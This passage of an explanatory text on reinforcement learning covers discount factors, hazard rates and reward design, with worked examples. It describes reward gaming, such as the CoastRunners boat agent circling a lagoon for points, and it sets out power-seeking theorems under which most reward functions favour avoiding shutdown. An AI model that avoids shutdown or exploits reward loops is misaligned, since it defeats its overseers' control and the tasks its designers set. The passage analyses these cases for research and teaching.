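which grows without limit. Every particular p below 1 has a finite value, but the average is infinite because of the hazards very close to zero. The chances of survival are the same as for the earlier machine whose hazard falls as 1/(k + 1), so a discount of 0.9 again gives a value of about 2.6. A discount of 0.99 gives about 4.7.

The result depends heavily on how the agent spreads its belief over very small hazards. Suppose it rules out hazards below one in a million. If it considers all the others equally likely, the undiscounted value is about 14. If it gives equal weight to each factor of ten, so that a hazard between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 10% and 100%, the value is about 72,000. The agent can't choose between these two assumptions by watching short runs, because the assumptions differ mainly in the weight they give to hazards that almost never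 end a short run.

### Sozou's derivation of hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists find that the weight people give to future rewards often falls steeply at first and more slowly later. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and a constant discount factor can't reproduce it. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) showed that a person should discount this way if they face a constant hazard of losing the reward but don't know how large it is.

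The derivation uses continuous time. If a reward can disappear at a known rate λ, it is still available after time t with probability e^(−λt). For example, a rival might raid an animal's food store, or a borrower might default. Now suppose the person doesn't know λ and believes that it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging over the possible rates gives

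∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

The average falls quickly at first because high rates remove many of the rewards. It falls more slowly later because rewards that last a long time probably have a low rate. When k = 1 and t is a whole number, the formula gives 1/(t + 1), the same result as weighting every survival probability equally.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that the usual constant discount in reinforcement learning corresponds to complete certainty about the hazard. Different beliefs about the hazard lead to different discount curves, even if they have the same average.

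People who discount hyperbolically can change their minds as a reward gets closer. Suppose a person divides each reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in years and k is 1 per year, and compares 10 units in 11 years with 15 units in 13 years. The first is worth 10/12, or about 0.83, and the second 15/14, or about 1.07, so the person prefers to wait for the larger reward. Ten years later, if the person measures the delays from the new date, the rewards are worth 10/2 = 5 and 15/4 = 3.75, so the person switches to the smaller one.

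Someone who learns from the ten years would not switch. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses Bayes' rule to update the belief about the hazard as time passes. If the reward is still available after ten years, the expected hazard falls from 1 to 1/11 per year. The two rewards are then worth about 9.2 and 11.8, so the larger one is still better. Sozou's derivation explains the shape of the curve at any one time, but it doesn't by itself explain why people reverse their choices. Starting again with the original curve would make sense only if the risk to these rewards were new each time.

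### How errors in a model grow with the horizon

Agents usually have to estimate the hazard from data, and an error in the estimate changes the calculated value as much as a permanent change of the same size in the hazard would. Suppose a machine that never breaks down earns 1 per step, but the agent estimates its hazard at 0.1%. With γ = 0.9, the agent calculates a value of 9.91 instead of 10, an error of 0.09. With γ = 0.99, it calculates 91 instead of 100, an error of 9. Making the effective horizon ten times longer therefore makes the error about a hundred times larger.

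Errors in the reward grow more slowly. If the agent overestimates each reward by 0.001, the value is too high by 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states a general result of this kind, known as a simulation lemma. Let e be the largest error in any expected reward. Let d be the largest error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, adding up the differences over all next states. If rewards can't exceed R, then the error in the value of any policy is at most

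e/(1 − γ) + γdR / (2(1 − γ)²).

The horizon appears twice in the second term because a mistaken transition can put the agent in a state whose value is wrong by up to R/(1 − γ), and this can happen at every step. In the machine example with γ = 0.99, d is 0.002 because the agent moves 0.001 of probability from surviving to breaking down. The limit is 9.9 and the actual error is 9, so the error is close to the worst case even for this simple machine.

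*CyberWorld* (2026), a paper on training automated defenders of computer networks, uses a similar bound and credits the argument to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh asked how accurate a learned model must be to predict the value of every policy within a given error. Their proof sets aside very unlikely transitions, since runs that include them contribute little to the expected return. For the other transitions, a small error in the probability is also small as a percentage, and the proof shows how these percentage errors build up over a run.

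The original result is more demanding than the modern bound. For a fixed error in the value, the permitted error in each probability shrinks with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires estimates that are 16 times as accurate. To guarantee this accuracy, Kearns and Singh use a number of visits to each state that grows with the eighth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the visits by 256. That many visits is sufficient, but an agent may need far fewer. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), Lobel and Parr showed in 2024 that better analysis can't remove the general bound's dependence on the horizon.

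A small hazard is especially hard to estimate. A machine with a hazard of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 steps without a breakdown. An agent that has seen one such run can't reliably tell this machine from one with a hazard of one in a million. Without a discount, their values are 1,000 and a million. With γ = 0.99, they are about 91 and 100, so confusing the two machines causes a much smaller error in the estimated value.

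### Why a shorter horizon can lead to better plans

An agent can therefore do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one that measures its success. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses this for agents that estimate a model from data and then follow the best policy in that model. It bounds the loss by the sum of two terms. The first comes from ignoring later rewards and shrinks as the planning discount factor rises towards the true one. The second comes from errors in the model and grows with the square of the planning horizon, but shrinks as the agent gets more data.

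A shorter horizon also limits the number of policies that can look best because of errors in the data. If the planning discount is zero, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever it believes about the transitions. As the discount rises, more policies could be best under some set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be best when the discount is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the same highest reward. Having more candidates makes it easier to pick a policy that fits the errors in the data, much as a complicated curve can fit the noise in measurements.

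Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a true discount of 0.99. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with more data. In these problems each action leads at random to one of five states, so its effects probably fade within a few steps. Short horizons would therefore do better here than in a task where an early mistake is permanent.

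The paper also tested a planner that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. The planner did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and the best number of steps rose with the number of simulations.

More recent work finds similar effects. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude that a shorter horizon may be especially helpful when the agent can't observe the whole state. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far ahead a planner looked on four control tasks without retraining its model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual 6 steps, even though the planner made a new plan after every real observation.

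A model that predicts the next step well can still be a poor guide to later ones. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. Over the longer horizon, planning with the two versions that were most accurate at one step worked worse than choosing actions at random. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, and a comparison of only three can't show which difference caused the poor planning.

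Shortening the horizon can also remove the reason to gather information. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), some agents gave extra value to observations that reduced their uncertainty. On two tasks that required several observations, discounts of 0.9 and 0.95 made these agents as short-sighted as agents that planned only for reward. With a discount of 0.99, their success rates were 7 and 22 percentage points higher than the reward-only agents' rates.

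## Why can a small positive reward for being in a state outweigh every alternative?

An agent that stays in a state can collect its reward at every step, while a one-time alternative gives a single reward. If the combined factor β is close enough to 1, the repeated reward is worth more, however small it is. This applies only to alternatives that end the stream of rewards. A different state that gives slightly more reward per step, for just as long, is still better.

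### Staying or leaving

Suppose the machine receives an exit reward G if it chooses to stop, and nothing if it breaks down. Staying forever is worth r/(1 − β) and leaving now is worth G, so staying is better when

r > (1 − β)G.

The right-hand side is the reward per step that, if received forever, has a discounted value of exactly G. For G = 500, it is 0.5 at β = 0.999 and 0.05 at β = 0.9999. This threshold is proportional to 1 − β, so for any positive r and any fixed G, staying is better once β is close enough to 1. But for any fixed r and β, leaving is better if G is large enough. For example, a reward of 0.001 per step outweighs a one-time reward of a million only if β is within a billionth of 1.

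The action with the higher expected value can also be the one that usually earns less. With r = 0.06, no discount and a survival probability of 0.9999 per step, staying has an expected value of 600, which is more than an exit reward of 500. But the machine must run for more than 8,000 steps to earn 500, and in about 57% of runs it breaks down first.

The threshold would be lower if the machine also received G when it broke down. It would then lose only the later step rewards in a breakdown, and solving the Bellman equation again gives r > (1 − γ)G. With no discount, any positive r would justify staying, because the machine would be certain to receive G eventually.

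### Leaving now or never

The machine could also stay for n steps and then leave. It would collect the first n terms of the series, and G with the weight βⁿ. Writing V for r/(1 − β), the value of staying forever, this plan is worth

(1 − βⁿ)V + βⁿG.

The value of staying for some number of steps and then leaving is a weighted average of V, the value of staying forever, and G, the value of leaving now, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. With r = 1, G = 500 and β = 0.999, staying forever is worth 1,000, leaving now is worth 500, and leaving after 693 steps is worth about 750. With r = 0.3, staying forever is worth 300 and leaving after 693 steps is worth about 400, still less than leaving now. Apart from ties, the best plan is therefore to leave at once or never. A machine that has survived another step faces the same choice as before, so it has no new reason to leave.

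The argument assumes that r, β and G stay constant. If the step reward starts at 1 and falls by 1% per step, the machine should stay for 69 steps and leave when the reward drops below the threshold of 0.5. If the reward stays at 1 but the machine has to stop after 100 steps and can still collect G then, staying until the deadline is worth about 548, compared with 500 for leaving now.

### Alternatives that a small reward does not outweigh

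If the machine can pause and come back, it loses only the rewards it would have received during the pause. With a reward of 1 per step, pausing for ten steps loses it at most 10, however close β is to 1. The machine should therefore accept a bonus of 500 for pausing, unless the pause adds some risk of breakdown.

Leaving may also lead to another lasting stream of rewards. If switching takes no time and carries no penalty, the stream with the larger reward per step is worth more at every β. If switching takes time, a β closer to 1 makes the agent more willing to leave for the larger reward. Suppose the agent can give up a reward of 1 per step, travel for 10 steps with no reward, and then receive 1.02 per step. At β = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving about 92. At β = 0.999, staying is worth 1,000 and moving about 1,010.

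When the streams have different hazards, the one with the smaller reward can be worth more because it lasts longer. Without a discount, a reward of 1 with a hazard of one in 1,000 is worth 1,000, while a reward of 5 with a hazard of one in 100 is worth 500. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 91 and 251, so the stream with the larger reward is worth more. Any fixed discount limits how much value a stream can gain by lasting longer.

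### Rewards that the agent can collect again

A reward for making progress can become a stream if the agent can undo the progress and make it again. Suppose a checkpoint pays c every time the agent passes it, a loop back to it takes k steps, and finishing pays G and ends the run. For an agent at the checkpoint, circling forever is worth

c + cβᵏ + cβ²ᵏ + … = c/(1 − βᵏ),

so circling beats finishing at once when c > (1 − βᵏ)G. With G = 500 and a loop of 10 steps, the checkpoint has to pay about 5 at β = 0.999, but only about 0.5 at β = 0.9999. If the designer sets the checkpoint reward to 1, the best policy is to finish in the first case and to circle in the second.

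In an early example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to an often-repeated account, an early version of the reward function rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles. Half of every circle brings the bicycle closer to a distant goal, so the agent earns the reward again on each lap. An equal penalty for riding away would cancel the gain, apart from the effect of discounting.

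The best-known case is from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. But the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could have scored by completing the course in the normal way.

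The game did not directly reward progress around the course, and the post mentions no separate points for finishing. G may therefore have been small or zero, in which case the loop could be worth more than finishing even if β was not close to 1. DeepMind (2020) uses the race as an example of reward shaping (adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn). It says the reward for hitting targets changed the best policy from finishing to circling. The post describes one agent in one game, so it shows that a training algorithm can find such a loop but not how often this happens.

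Rewards for behaviour are common in more practical work too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 used reward shaping, such as rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. If a car receives such a reward at every step and the drive ends on arrival, it collects less of that reward by arriving sooner. One of the paper's checks is to ask whether the reward encourages the bad behaviour when a trained agent repeatedly behaves badly.

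### Why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

The result in each of these examples depends on one particular set of rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which choices would be best under most possible rewards. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the reward for each state. For any reward function, it considers every way of reassigning its numbers among the states. "Most" reward functions favour one choice over another if, for every starting set of numbers, at least as many of these assignments favour the first choice as favour the second.

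The proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose shutting down is best because the shutdown state has a very high reward. If we swap that reward with that of another state where the agent could stay forever, staying on becomes best. The swap pairs each reward assignment that favours shutdown with a different one that favours staying on, so the assignments that favour shutdown are never a majority.

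Suppose an agent can reach ten states, including shutdown, and stay in any of them forever. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it should go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. When the ten rewards are all different, only one in ten ways of assigning them to the states gives shutdown the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is the best choice in the other nine.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but ignoring its usual score. The "game over" screen is a terminal state. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other lasting patterns of states, so for most reward functions it is best to avoid dying immediately.

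In this model, an agent that enters the shutdown state keeps receiving that state's reward forever, as it would in any other state where it can stay. Shutdown is usually not the best option because it is only one of many reward streams the agent could choose. In the stay-or-leave inequality, by contrast, leaving is worse than staying because it gives a reward only once.

### How the result depends on the discount

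One of the paper's theorems holds at every discount factor, but only if the possible futures after one action contain an exact copy of the possible futures after the other, including how often and when the agent visits each state. The paper acknowledges that this condition is hard to satisfy.

The theorem about shutdown needs less symmetry, but it concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues leave the connection with discount factors slightly below 1 to future work. Blackwell's result gives part of that connection. In a finite problem, any policy that is optimal when γ is close enough to 1 also has the best average reward. So if no policy with the best average reward shuts down, no optimal policy at such a γ does either. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the rewards. If shutdown gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and another state gives 0.91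 but takes 10 steps without reward to reach, avoiding shutdown is better only if γ is above about 0.9989.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a version in which shutdown gives its reward only once. They assume that no reward is negative, because repeating a negative reward would make staying worse. Suppose shutdown is best, but the agent can be sure of returning repeatedly to some other state. If its expected number of visits to that state, discounted by γ, is greater than 1, swapping that state's reward with shutdown's makes shutdown a worse choice. At γ = 0.9, this condition holds for any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in forever. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. If n states meet the condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward assignments that settle the choice favour avoiding shutdown.

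### What "power" means in the theorem

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there. With V*(s) for the value of the best policy from state s and R(s) for that state's own reward,

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over possible reward functions.

The factor 1 − γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

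Power in this sense doesn't have to involve control over other people, and the best policy doesn't always seek it. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems assume an environment with finitely many states, an agent that can fully observe the current state, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI alignment.

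In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. It applies when changing an agent's goal can easily change its choice. If many more changes of goal would switch that choice from shutting down to staying on than the reverse, most goals lead the agent to stay on.

Krakovna and Kramar add a model of training in which they assume that an agent learns a goal that fits its behaviour during training, and that all such goals are equally likely. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. Training likewise leaves open the rewards of states the agent never visited, so the swapping argument applies to those states. The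 proof also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Real training may favour some of the fitting goals over others, and the paper lists the random choice of a goal as an assumption for later work to examine.

### Objections to the counting argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can infer little about what a particular agent will do from the number of reward functions that favour a choice. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. There are many other ways to harm her, and each adds ways to reassign his values so that he would prefer a crime, but none makes him more likely to commit one. An agent trained on reasonably good data might have similarly stable values. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward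 function and that some reward functions may be more likely than others. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how a model divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would actually enter it, designers could easily make them harmless. If we instead expect an agent to treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

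The stay-or-leave inequality doesn't have this problem, because it uses the agent's actual rewards. If every state in Dreamland gives a reward of r per step, the agent's value there is r/(1 − β), however many states the network has.

Another objection is that an agent that avoids shutdown need not take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that an agent can value its options without pursuing them at any cost, much as most people want money but wouldn't rob a bank. He reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

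How long an agent has a reason to keep running also depends on its goal. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival helps this robot only until it has fetched the coffee, while broader goals give a reason to survive for much longer. If the robot receives a single reward for delivering the coffee and zero afterwards, then after the delivery, running and shutting down have the same value at every β.

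## What happens when ordinary moments carry negative reward?

If every step carries a negative reward, running longer adds to the loss, so an agent that maximises expected return will accept a penalty to end the run. The largest penalty it will accept grows as the combined factor β approaches 1. A long horizon therefore makes leaving more attractive, the opposite of its effect when rewards are positive, and can even make a breakdown count as a gain. Steps with negative reward can still be worth taking if they lead to a benefit, or to a good enough chance of one.

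### Paying to leave

Suppose the machine loses c at every step, so that r = −c. If it always runs, the geometric series gives V = −c/(1 − β). Let D be the penalty for choosing to stop, with no penalty for breaking down. Stopping now is better than running forever when

D < c/(1 − β),

which is the earlier stay-or-leave inequality with both signs reversed. For c = 1, the machine accepts any penalty below 10 at β = 0.9, below 100 at β = 0.99 and below 1,000 at β = 0.999.

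An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, adds a choice of where to leave from. An agent loses 1 per step in one state and 2 per step in another. From either state, an attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.1. With no discount, trying to leave from the cheaper state is worth −1/0.1 = −10, as Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, calculates. Trying from the other state is worth −20. An agent there does better to move to the cheaper state first, which succeeds with probability 0.8 per attempt, and then try to leave. That plan is worth −2/0.8 − 10 = −12.5. (Busa's solution has −15, but its own equation gives −12.5.)

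A deadline limits how much an agent can save by leaving. With N steps left, it saves at most c(1 − βᴺ)/(1 − β), or cN if there is no discount or risk. *DERAIL* (2020) uses a task with a deadline to test algorithms that learn from demonstrations. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a terminal state. In one version every reward is −1, so it should leave at once, and in the other every reward is +1, so it should stay. An algorithm that always assigns negative rewards does well on the first version and badly on the second, so a good score on the first alone doesn't show that the algorithm has learned anything about the task.

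*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same incentive in a simulated pendulum. The simulation ended early if the pendulum tilted too far. When the controller minimised costs, this rule created a local optimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves, at which the pendulum tilted past the limit and so avoided further costs. The paper suggests a penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step that doesn't end the run. By the inequality above, the early-ending penalty must exceed the cost of the rest of a good run, so longer tasks need larger penalties.

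### When a breakdown becomes a gain

An extra one-time risk ε of breaking down costs the machine εγV when V is positive. When each step costs c and the machine can't stop, V is negative, and the same risk adds

εγc/(1 − β).

Suppose each step carries a reward of −1 (c = 1) and the chance of breakdown is one in 1,000 per step. Without discounting, the agent would give up to 10 units of reward for an extra 1% risk of breakdown at a single step. With γ = 0.99, it would give up about 0.9. A machine earning 1 per step would give up the same amounts to avoid that risk.

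Safety measures become less attractive for the same reason. The repair that cut the hazard from 10% to 1% was worth about 45 for a machine earning 1 per step. For a machine losing 1 per step, the repair is worth about −45 and continuing without it is worth −9.2, so skipping the repair has the higher value.

The agent is no longer drawn to risk if it can stop without penalty, because its value then can't fall below zero and a breakdown is no better than stopping. If stopping carries a penalty D, the agent's value can't fall below −D, so a penalty-free breakdown can raise it by at most D. A designer who penalises deliberate shutdown but not accidents therefore gives the agent a reason to have accidents.

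Suppose instead that a breakdown carries the same penalty as stopping. As with an exit reward that the agent also receives on breakdown, γ then replaces β. Stopping now is better when D < c/(1 − γ), so D must be larger than this for the agent to avoid breakdowns. With no discount, the agent stops at once however large D is.

### A grid with two exits

*Making Complex Decisions* works through a small example in which the best policy depends on how unpleasant each step is. The agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high:

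| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | Exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | Blocked | | Exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | Start | | | |

The notation (3,1) means the square in column 3, row 1. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. If it runs into the edge or the blocked square, it stays put. From the start, for example, "up" leads to (1,2) with probability 0.8 and to (2,1) with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Because of these slips, the fixed plan of moving up twice and then right three times reaches the +1 exit only about 33% of the time. The agent therefore needs a policy that gives an action for every square.

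The agent receives the same step reward r in every square except the exits, and there is no discount. The chapter's standard value is r = −0.04, so a run that reaches the +1 exit after 10 steps totals 0.6. This small penalty adds up if the agent never reaches an exit. In *MDP*, Hahsler ran one policy with randomly chosen moves 1,000 times from the start. Every run reached the cut-off of 100 moves without finding an exit and scored −4, which is worse than walking straight into the −1 exit.

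Once we fix a policy, its value is a straight line in r:

V = (chance of the +1 exit − chance of the −1 exit) + r × (average number of moves).

Another exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* hints at using this fact to find the values of r at which the best policy changes. If one policy is safer but slower than another, their lines cross once. The faster one becomes better when the cost of a move exceeds the loss in average exit reward divided by the number of moves saved. As r falls, the best policy can therefore only get quicker or stay the same. From the start square, the results are:

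| Step reward r | Average moves to an exit | Chance of the −1 exit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Never leaves | 0 |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | 7.7 | 0 |
| −0.04 | 6.7 | 1.4% |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| Below about −1.65 | 5.0 | 89% |

### Why the best policy changes

When r is above 0, the agent collects a reward at every step, so it avoids both exits. Its choice of move matters in only three squares. In (3,3), beside the +1 exit, it moves left. In (3,2), beside the −1 exit, it moves left into the blocked square. In (4,1), below the −1 exit, it moves down into the edge. None of these moves can slip into an exit. Every policy that avoids the exits has an infinite total, so all of them tie. A discount would raise the boundary slightly above 0. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 100r, so the +1 exit is still the better choice until r exceeds 0.01.

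When the reward per move is between −0.0221 and 0, the agent heads for the +1 exit and avoids any risk of entering the −1 exit. It still pushes against the blocked square in (3,2) and against the edge in (4,1) until a slip carries it away. In (4,1) this takes 10 moves on average. Moving left would get it out of the corner much sooner, but with a one-in-nine chance of ending in the −1 exit. Since the exits differ by 2, that chance lowers the expected reward from the exits by 0.222. Moving left also shortens the average run by about 10.03 moves, so it becomes worthwhile when the penalty per move exceeds 0.222/10.03, or 0.0221.

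At r = −0.04, the agent accepts the risk in both squares but still avoids the shortcut from (3,1), which goes up past the −1 exit. The two routes are close in value. Hahsler's calculation, which attaches rewards to moves instead of squares, gives 0.651 for going left, the long way round, and 0.633 for the shortcut.

When the reward for each ordinary moment is between −0.4278 and −0.0850, the agent takes the shortest route to the +1 exit, including the shortcut, and accepts the risk of falling into the −1 exit. From the start, the two routes around the blocked square are equally long, and the agent goes up first because that route stays farther from the −1 exit.

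At still lower rewards, the best policy includes moving into the −1 exit. In (4,1), moving up into the exit is better than moving left once the value of being in (3,1) falls below −1. At r = −0.04, the same move is a serious mistake. Hahsler tested a rule of going up and then right, which leads from (4,1) into the −1 exit. Its average score from that square was −0.87, compared with 0.43 for the best policy.

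When the reward per move is below −1.6284, according to the chapter, the agent heads straight for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. From the start, it turns right towards the −1 exit, which is four moves away if nothing goes wrong, while the +1 exit is five. The shorter route avoids more negative reward than the difference of 2 between the exits, partly because slips make the average saving larger than one move. The agent still heads for the +1 exit from squares closer to it, such as those in the top row.

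The chapter draws four policies and mentions six others. Comparing the moves in each square gives nine thresholds, which separate ten policies:

| As r falls below | Square | The agent now moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,3) | Right, into the +1 exit |
| −0.022 | (4,1) | Left, away from the corner |
| −0.027 | (3,2) | Up, towards the +1 exit |
| −0.045 | (3,1) | Up, by the shortcut |
| −0.085 | (2,1) | Right, towards the shortcut |
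| −0.45 | (4,1) | Up, into the −1 exit |
| −0.73 | (1,1) | Right, towards the bad exit |
| −1.56 | (3,1) | Right, towards (4,1) |
| −1.65 | (3,2) | Right, into the −1 exit |

Two of the boundaries printed in the chapter, −1.6284 and −0.4278, are slightly higher than the values in this table. The difference affects what the agent does in (3,2). *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describes the policy below −1.6284 with an exception for (3,2), where the agent still goes towards the +1 exit. This exception holds only down to about −1.65. At r = −2, walking into the −1 exit from (3,2) is worth about −3.6, which is better than the value of going up, about −3.9.

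### How long to endure a cost

In the grid, the agent accepts some costly steps because they lead to the +1 exit. A simpler case shows how many such steps a benefit can justify. Suppose the machine must take n steps that cost c each, after which it receives a one-time benefit B and the run ends. If it can stop now for nothing, continuing is worthwhile when the discounted benefit exceeds the discounted costs:

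βⁿB > c(1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β).

If K is c/(1 − β), the size of the discounted loss from a reward of −c at every step forever, this condition becomes βⁿ > K/(B + K). With c = 1, B = 100 and β = 0.95, K is 20, so βⁿ must be greater than 1/6. The agent will therefore endure at most 34 steps. The plan is worth about 1 at 34 steps and slightly less than zero at 35.

| β | Most steps worth enduring for B = 100 | For B = 1,000 |
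|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 238 |
| 1 | 99 | 999 |

Making the benefit ten times larger roughly doubles the number of steps at β = 0.9 and multiplies it by ten when there is no discount or risk. With β below 1, the discounted value of even a very large benefit soon becomes small as the delay grows.

If the factor of 0.95 is entirely a survival probability, the agent will start the 34-step plan even though only about 17% of machines survive to receive the benefit. The rest receive negative reward at each step until they break down. An agent that starts has no reason to stop partway, because past rewards don't affect the value of continuing and the benefit is closer. After 10 steps, the remaining 24 steps, including the benefit, have a value of about 15.

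A penalty for stopping makes the agent endure more steps of negative reward. If stopping now carries a penalty of D, continuing is better when βⁿ(B + K) > K − D. In the example with β = 0.95, a penalty of 10 raises the limit from 34 steps to 48. A penalty above 20 removes the limit, because even a reward of −c at every step forever would be better than stopping.

The order of gains and losses also matters. In an exercise from *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent can either gain 50 now and lose 1 at each of the next 100 steps, or lose 50 now and gain 1 at each of those steps. The second option has the higher undiscounted total, 50 compared with −50, but it is better only if γ is above about 0.984.

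### Continuing in order to find out

A possible benefit can justify steps with negative reward if the agent can stop when things turn out badly. Suppose the agent loses 1 at the present step and then learns which of two futures it faces. It will earn 1 per step from then on with probability 0.2, and lose 1 per step with probability 0.8. At β = 0.9, the good future is worth 10 and the bad one −10, each valued at its first step.

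If the machine must keep running whatever it learns, continuing is worth

−1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10)) = −6.4,

so it should stop now. If it can stop for nothing after learning, the bad future is worth 0 instead of −10, and continuing is worth

−1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.8.

The agent should then take the step with negative reward, even though the average future is bad too. Being able to stop later raises the value of continuing by 7.2. The Bellman equation includes this option value because it takes the highest action value in each next state before averaging over those states. An agent that averages the two futures first and then decides whether to continue will stop too soon.

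If the machine can stop later, continuing is worthwhile when the chance of the good future is above about 11%, compared with about 56% if it can't. A longer horizon widens this difference. At β = 0.99, the good future is worth 100, and a chance of just over 1% is enough if the machine can stop later. If it can't, a 20% chance of the good future makes continuing worth about −60, compared with −6.4 at β = 0.9.

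The option loses value if stopping later carries a penalty. If the machine can stop now without penalty but incurs a penalty of D for stopping after it learns the bad news, continuing is worth 0.8 − 0.72D for any D up to 10. Stopping now is therefore better when D is above about 1.1. The option is also worth less if the news takes longer to arrive. If the machine received a reward of −1 at each of two steps before learning anything, continuing would be worth −1.9 + 0.81 × 2, or about −0.3.

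The news might also arrive at an unknown time. Suppose the machine loses 1 per step while it waits, and each step has a 2% chance of leading to the good future. At β = 0.9, the good future is worth 10, so the chance of reaching it adds only 0.18 per step. This is less than the 1 the machine loses by waiting, so it should stop at once. At β = 0.99, the good future is worth 100 and the chance adds 1.98. Waiting is then worth about 33, and the machine faces the same choice after every unsuccessful step. It should therefore keep waiting for as long as it survives, even after hundreds of losses, provided the chance really is still 2%.

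## Why can adding the same constant to every reward change what the agent does?

Adding a constant c to every step reward gives a run an extra c for each step it lasts. If every run lasts equally long, all policies gain the same amount and the best one stays best. If the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts, a positive constant favours policies that keep the run going, and a negative constant favours policies that end it sooner. A large enough constant can change which policy the agent chooses.

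### The rule from utility theory

Expected-utility theory assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks uncertain prospects by their average utility. The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. If we replace each utility U with kU + m, where k is positive, every average changes from E[U] to kE[U] + m, so the ranking stays the same.

For an agent that maximises expected return, the return is the utility. Doubling every reward, including any exit reward, doubles every return, so it never changes the agent's choice. Adding a constant is safe only if it adds the same amount to every return. A run that collects T step rewards gains

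c + cγ + cγ² + … + cγᵀ⁻¹ = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

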